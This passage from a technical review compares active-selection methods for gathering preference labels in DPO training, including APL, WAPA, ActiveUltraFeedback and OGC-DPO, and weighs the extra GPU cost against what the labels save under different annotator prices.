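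OGC-DPO beat random selection on both measures for all three models. It trains a small adapter for each objective to predict the annotator's preference, and scores a pair by

$$|p - \hat q| \times \text{novelty}$$

where $p$ is the policy's predicted preference and $\hat q$ is the adapter's estimate of how often the annotator would agree. The novelty term works like ActiveDPO's. The first factor estimates the size of the average push that a label would give to the margin, so OGC-DPO looks for labels that should correct the policy consistently. A confident prediction scores low if the adapter agrees with it, and so does an even split that the adapter also considers even.

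The method also differs from ActiveDPO and APO in requesting labels one objective at a time, which may explain some of its lead over them. Random selection could do this too. The method's first round is random because its adapters are still untrained.

### Where the base model makes its mistakes

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests APL's premise more directly. The task is to predict which of two responses each of a set of invented people would prefer, given a written profile of each person. Qwen3-4B first predicts every preference. A selection method then picks 20% of the comparisons to receive true labels, and the rest keep the model's predictions.

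The score in the next table is 100 minus the average squared error of the resulting labels, in percent. It measures the quality of the training data before any DPO training. Each column is a collection of profiles from one region.

| Selection | Africa | Asia | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.87 | 81.25 | 81.81 | 81.50 |
| APL, most certain pairs | 82.86 | 82.36 | 82.73 | 82.50 |
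| Random | 85.53 | 85.04 | 85.53 | 85.23 |
| Least certain pairs | 86.75 | 86.18 | 86.76 | 86.43 |
| Disagreement plus prompt diversity | 87.02 | 86.40 | 86.78 | 86.58 |
| WAPA | 90.38 | 89.84 | 90.22 | 90.08 |

Labelling a comparison removes the error on it, so labelling a random fifth of the comparisons should remove about a fifth of the total error, and it did. The fifth chosen by APL removed only 5% or 6%. APL favours the pairs on which the model is most certain, and Qwen3-4B already had most of those right. Labelling the least certain pairs worked better than random selection in all four regions.

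This is close to the opposite of what APL needs. But the predictions came from a model that had not been trained with DPO on these preferences, whereas APL normally recomputes its margins after every round of training. Early rounds of DPO could also add confident errors that this test could not have detected.

Ding and colleagues' method, WAPA, uses three larger models to predict the same preferences as Qwen3-4B, then requests labels where their average prediction implies that Qwen3-4B has made a large error. After DPO training, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average prediction quality between training on the model's own guesses and training entirely on true labels. It also beat random selection and APL. In a small human evaluation with 13 raters, answers from the WAPA policy had an average rank of 2.30 out of four, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for a policy trained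 on all true labels.

The preferences were synthetic, and larger models that can find Qwen3-4B's errors might also be good enough to label the data themselves. Even so, active selection clearly beat random selection with a recent model here, because it used information from outside the policy.

### When the responses come from many models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports the largest saving of 2026, with comparable or better results from as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. A separate reward model with an ensemble of small output networks supplies the predictions and their uncertainty, so the paper doesn't test the implicit reward.

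The pool of responses also differs. Thirty open models from 12 families each answer every prompt, and the method picks two of the answers for a language model to compare. One rule draws two plausible sets of rewards at random, then takes the best response under one and the worst under the other. Another picks the pair in which one response has the highest chance of beating the other under an optimistic estimate. Both tend to pick pairs with a large gap in quality. This resembles APL, except that the ensemble predicts the gap and the selection still includes some exploration.

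When the pool contains answers from both very small and much larger models, a good selection rule can improve a lot on picking two answers at random. Two samples from a single policy are usually more alike, so selection has less to gain. This may be why selection looks so much better here than in online DPO, though a direct test would need to keep the selection rule fixed and change only the pool.

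The one-sixth figure is relative to static ways of building a dataset, some of which need several annotations per prompt. One baseline in the same study needs no annotation. It pairs an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version and treats the larger model's answer as better. In that study, this was effective for DPO but not for training reward models. A developer who only wants DPO data for ordinary tasks should try this baseline before using any selection rule.

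### How much APL's computing costs

In tests by Oh and colleagues on one Nvidia H200, a cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 180.93 seconds with APL and 8.95 seconds with random selection. How much the extra time matters depends on how many labels each cycle produces. The heading of their timing table gives seconds per query, but the accompanying text defines a cycle by the training steps on a "newly queried batch".

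The batch reading is much more believable. At 64 labels per cycle, a run with 10,000 labels needs about 156 cycles, which take 23 minutes with random selection and just under 8 hours with APL. At one label per cycle, a single APL run would take three weeks, and the study's 81 APL runs would take more than four years of GPU time.

APL pays for itself if it saves a large enough share of the labels. Let $c$ be the price of one label, $g$ the price of a second of GPU time, and $t_A$ and $t_R$ the seconds per label with APL and random selection. The two methods cost the same when APL reaches equal quality with a share $s$ fewer labels, where

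$$s = \frac{g\,(t_A - t_R)}{c + g\,t_A}$$

The prices in the next table are illustrative round numbers, not market prices. GPU time costs 4 dollars an hour in every row.

| Annotator | Assumed price per label | Saving needed at 64 labels per cycle | Saving needed at 1 label per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $20 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Crowd worker | $0.50 | 0.6% | 27% |
| AI annotator | $0.001 | 72% | 95% |

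With human annotators and 64 labels per cycle, computing adds little to the total cost. APL would raise the GPU cost of a run with 10,000 labels from $1.60 to about $31, while the labels would cost $5,000 from crowd workers or $200,000 from experts. With expert labels, saving one in a thousand would cover the extra computing, so in that case Oh and colleagues are wrong to argue that a twentyfold overhead makes even marginal gains hard to justify. The case against APL is that it saved no labels in their experiments, so the extra computing would not pay off at any label price.

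With a cheap AI annotator, the overhead of active selection is enough to make random selection the better choice. Active selection would have to save nearly three-quarters of the labels to break even, and a developer could instead spend the same money on labelling more random pairs.

In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues found that APL matched random selection on Reddit posts with a quarter fewer labels. At 64 labels per cycle, that reduction would save money if a label costs more than about 8 seconds of GPU time. The threshold rises to about 8 minutes at one label per cycle. These figures assume that the timings carry over to other models and response lengths, which is only roughly true.

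Much of the compute goes to generating responses that nobody labels, and some comparisons don't show this. Vu and colleagues say selection takes little compute compared with generation and training, but they gave every method the same pool of 3,000 pairs, even though random selection needed at most 300 of them.

A developer can reduce this waste by choosing prompts before generating responses. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues group similar prompts into clusters and generate responses for a few from each. They then sample more often from clusters where the policy still favours the losing responses, and from clusters they have rarely tried. On Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models, this used about a third of the total computing needed to train on the whole pool, with no loss of accuracy.

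Their score for a labelled pair is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

It needs one pass through the policy and none through the reference policy. The argument for it is incomplete, because a large difference in log-probability does not guarantee a large gradient. The threefold saving is measured against the full pool, not against a random third of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues aim to save computing time, since a reward model supplies the labels, but a developer with human annotators could follow the same sequence of steps to run an active method without paying for thousands of unused responses.
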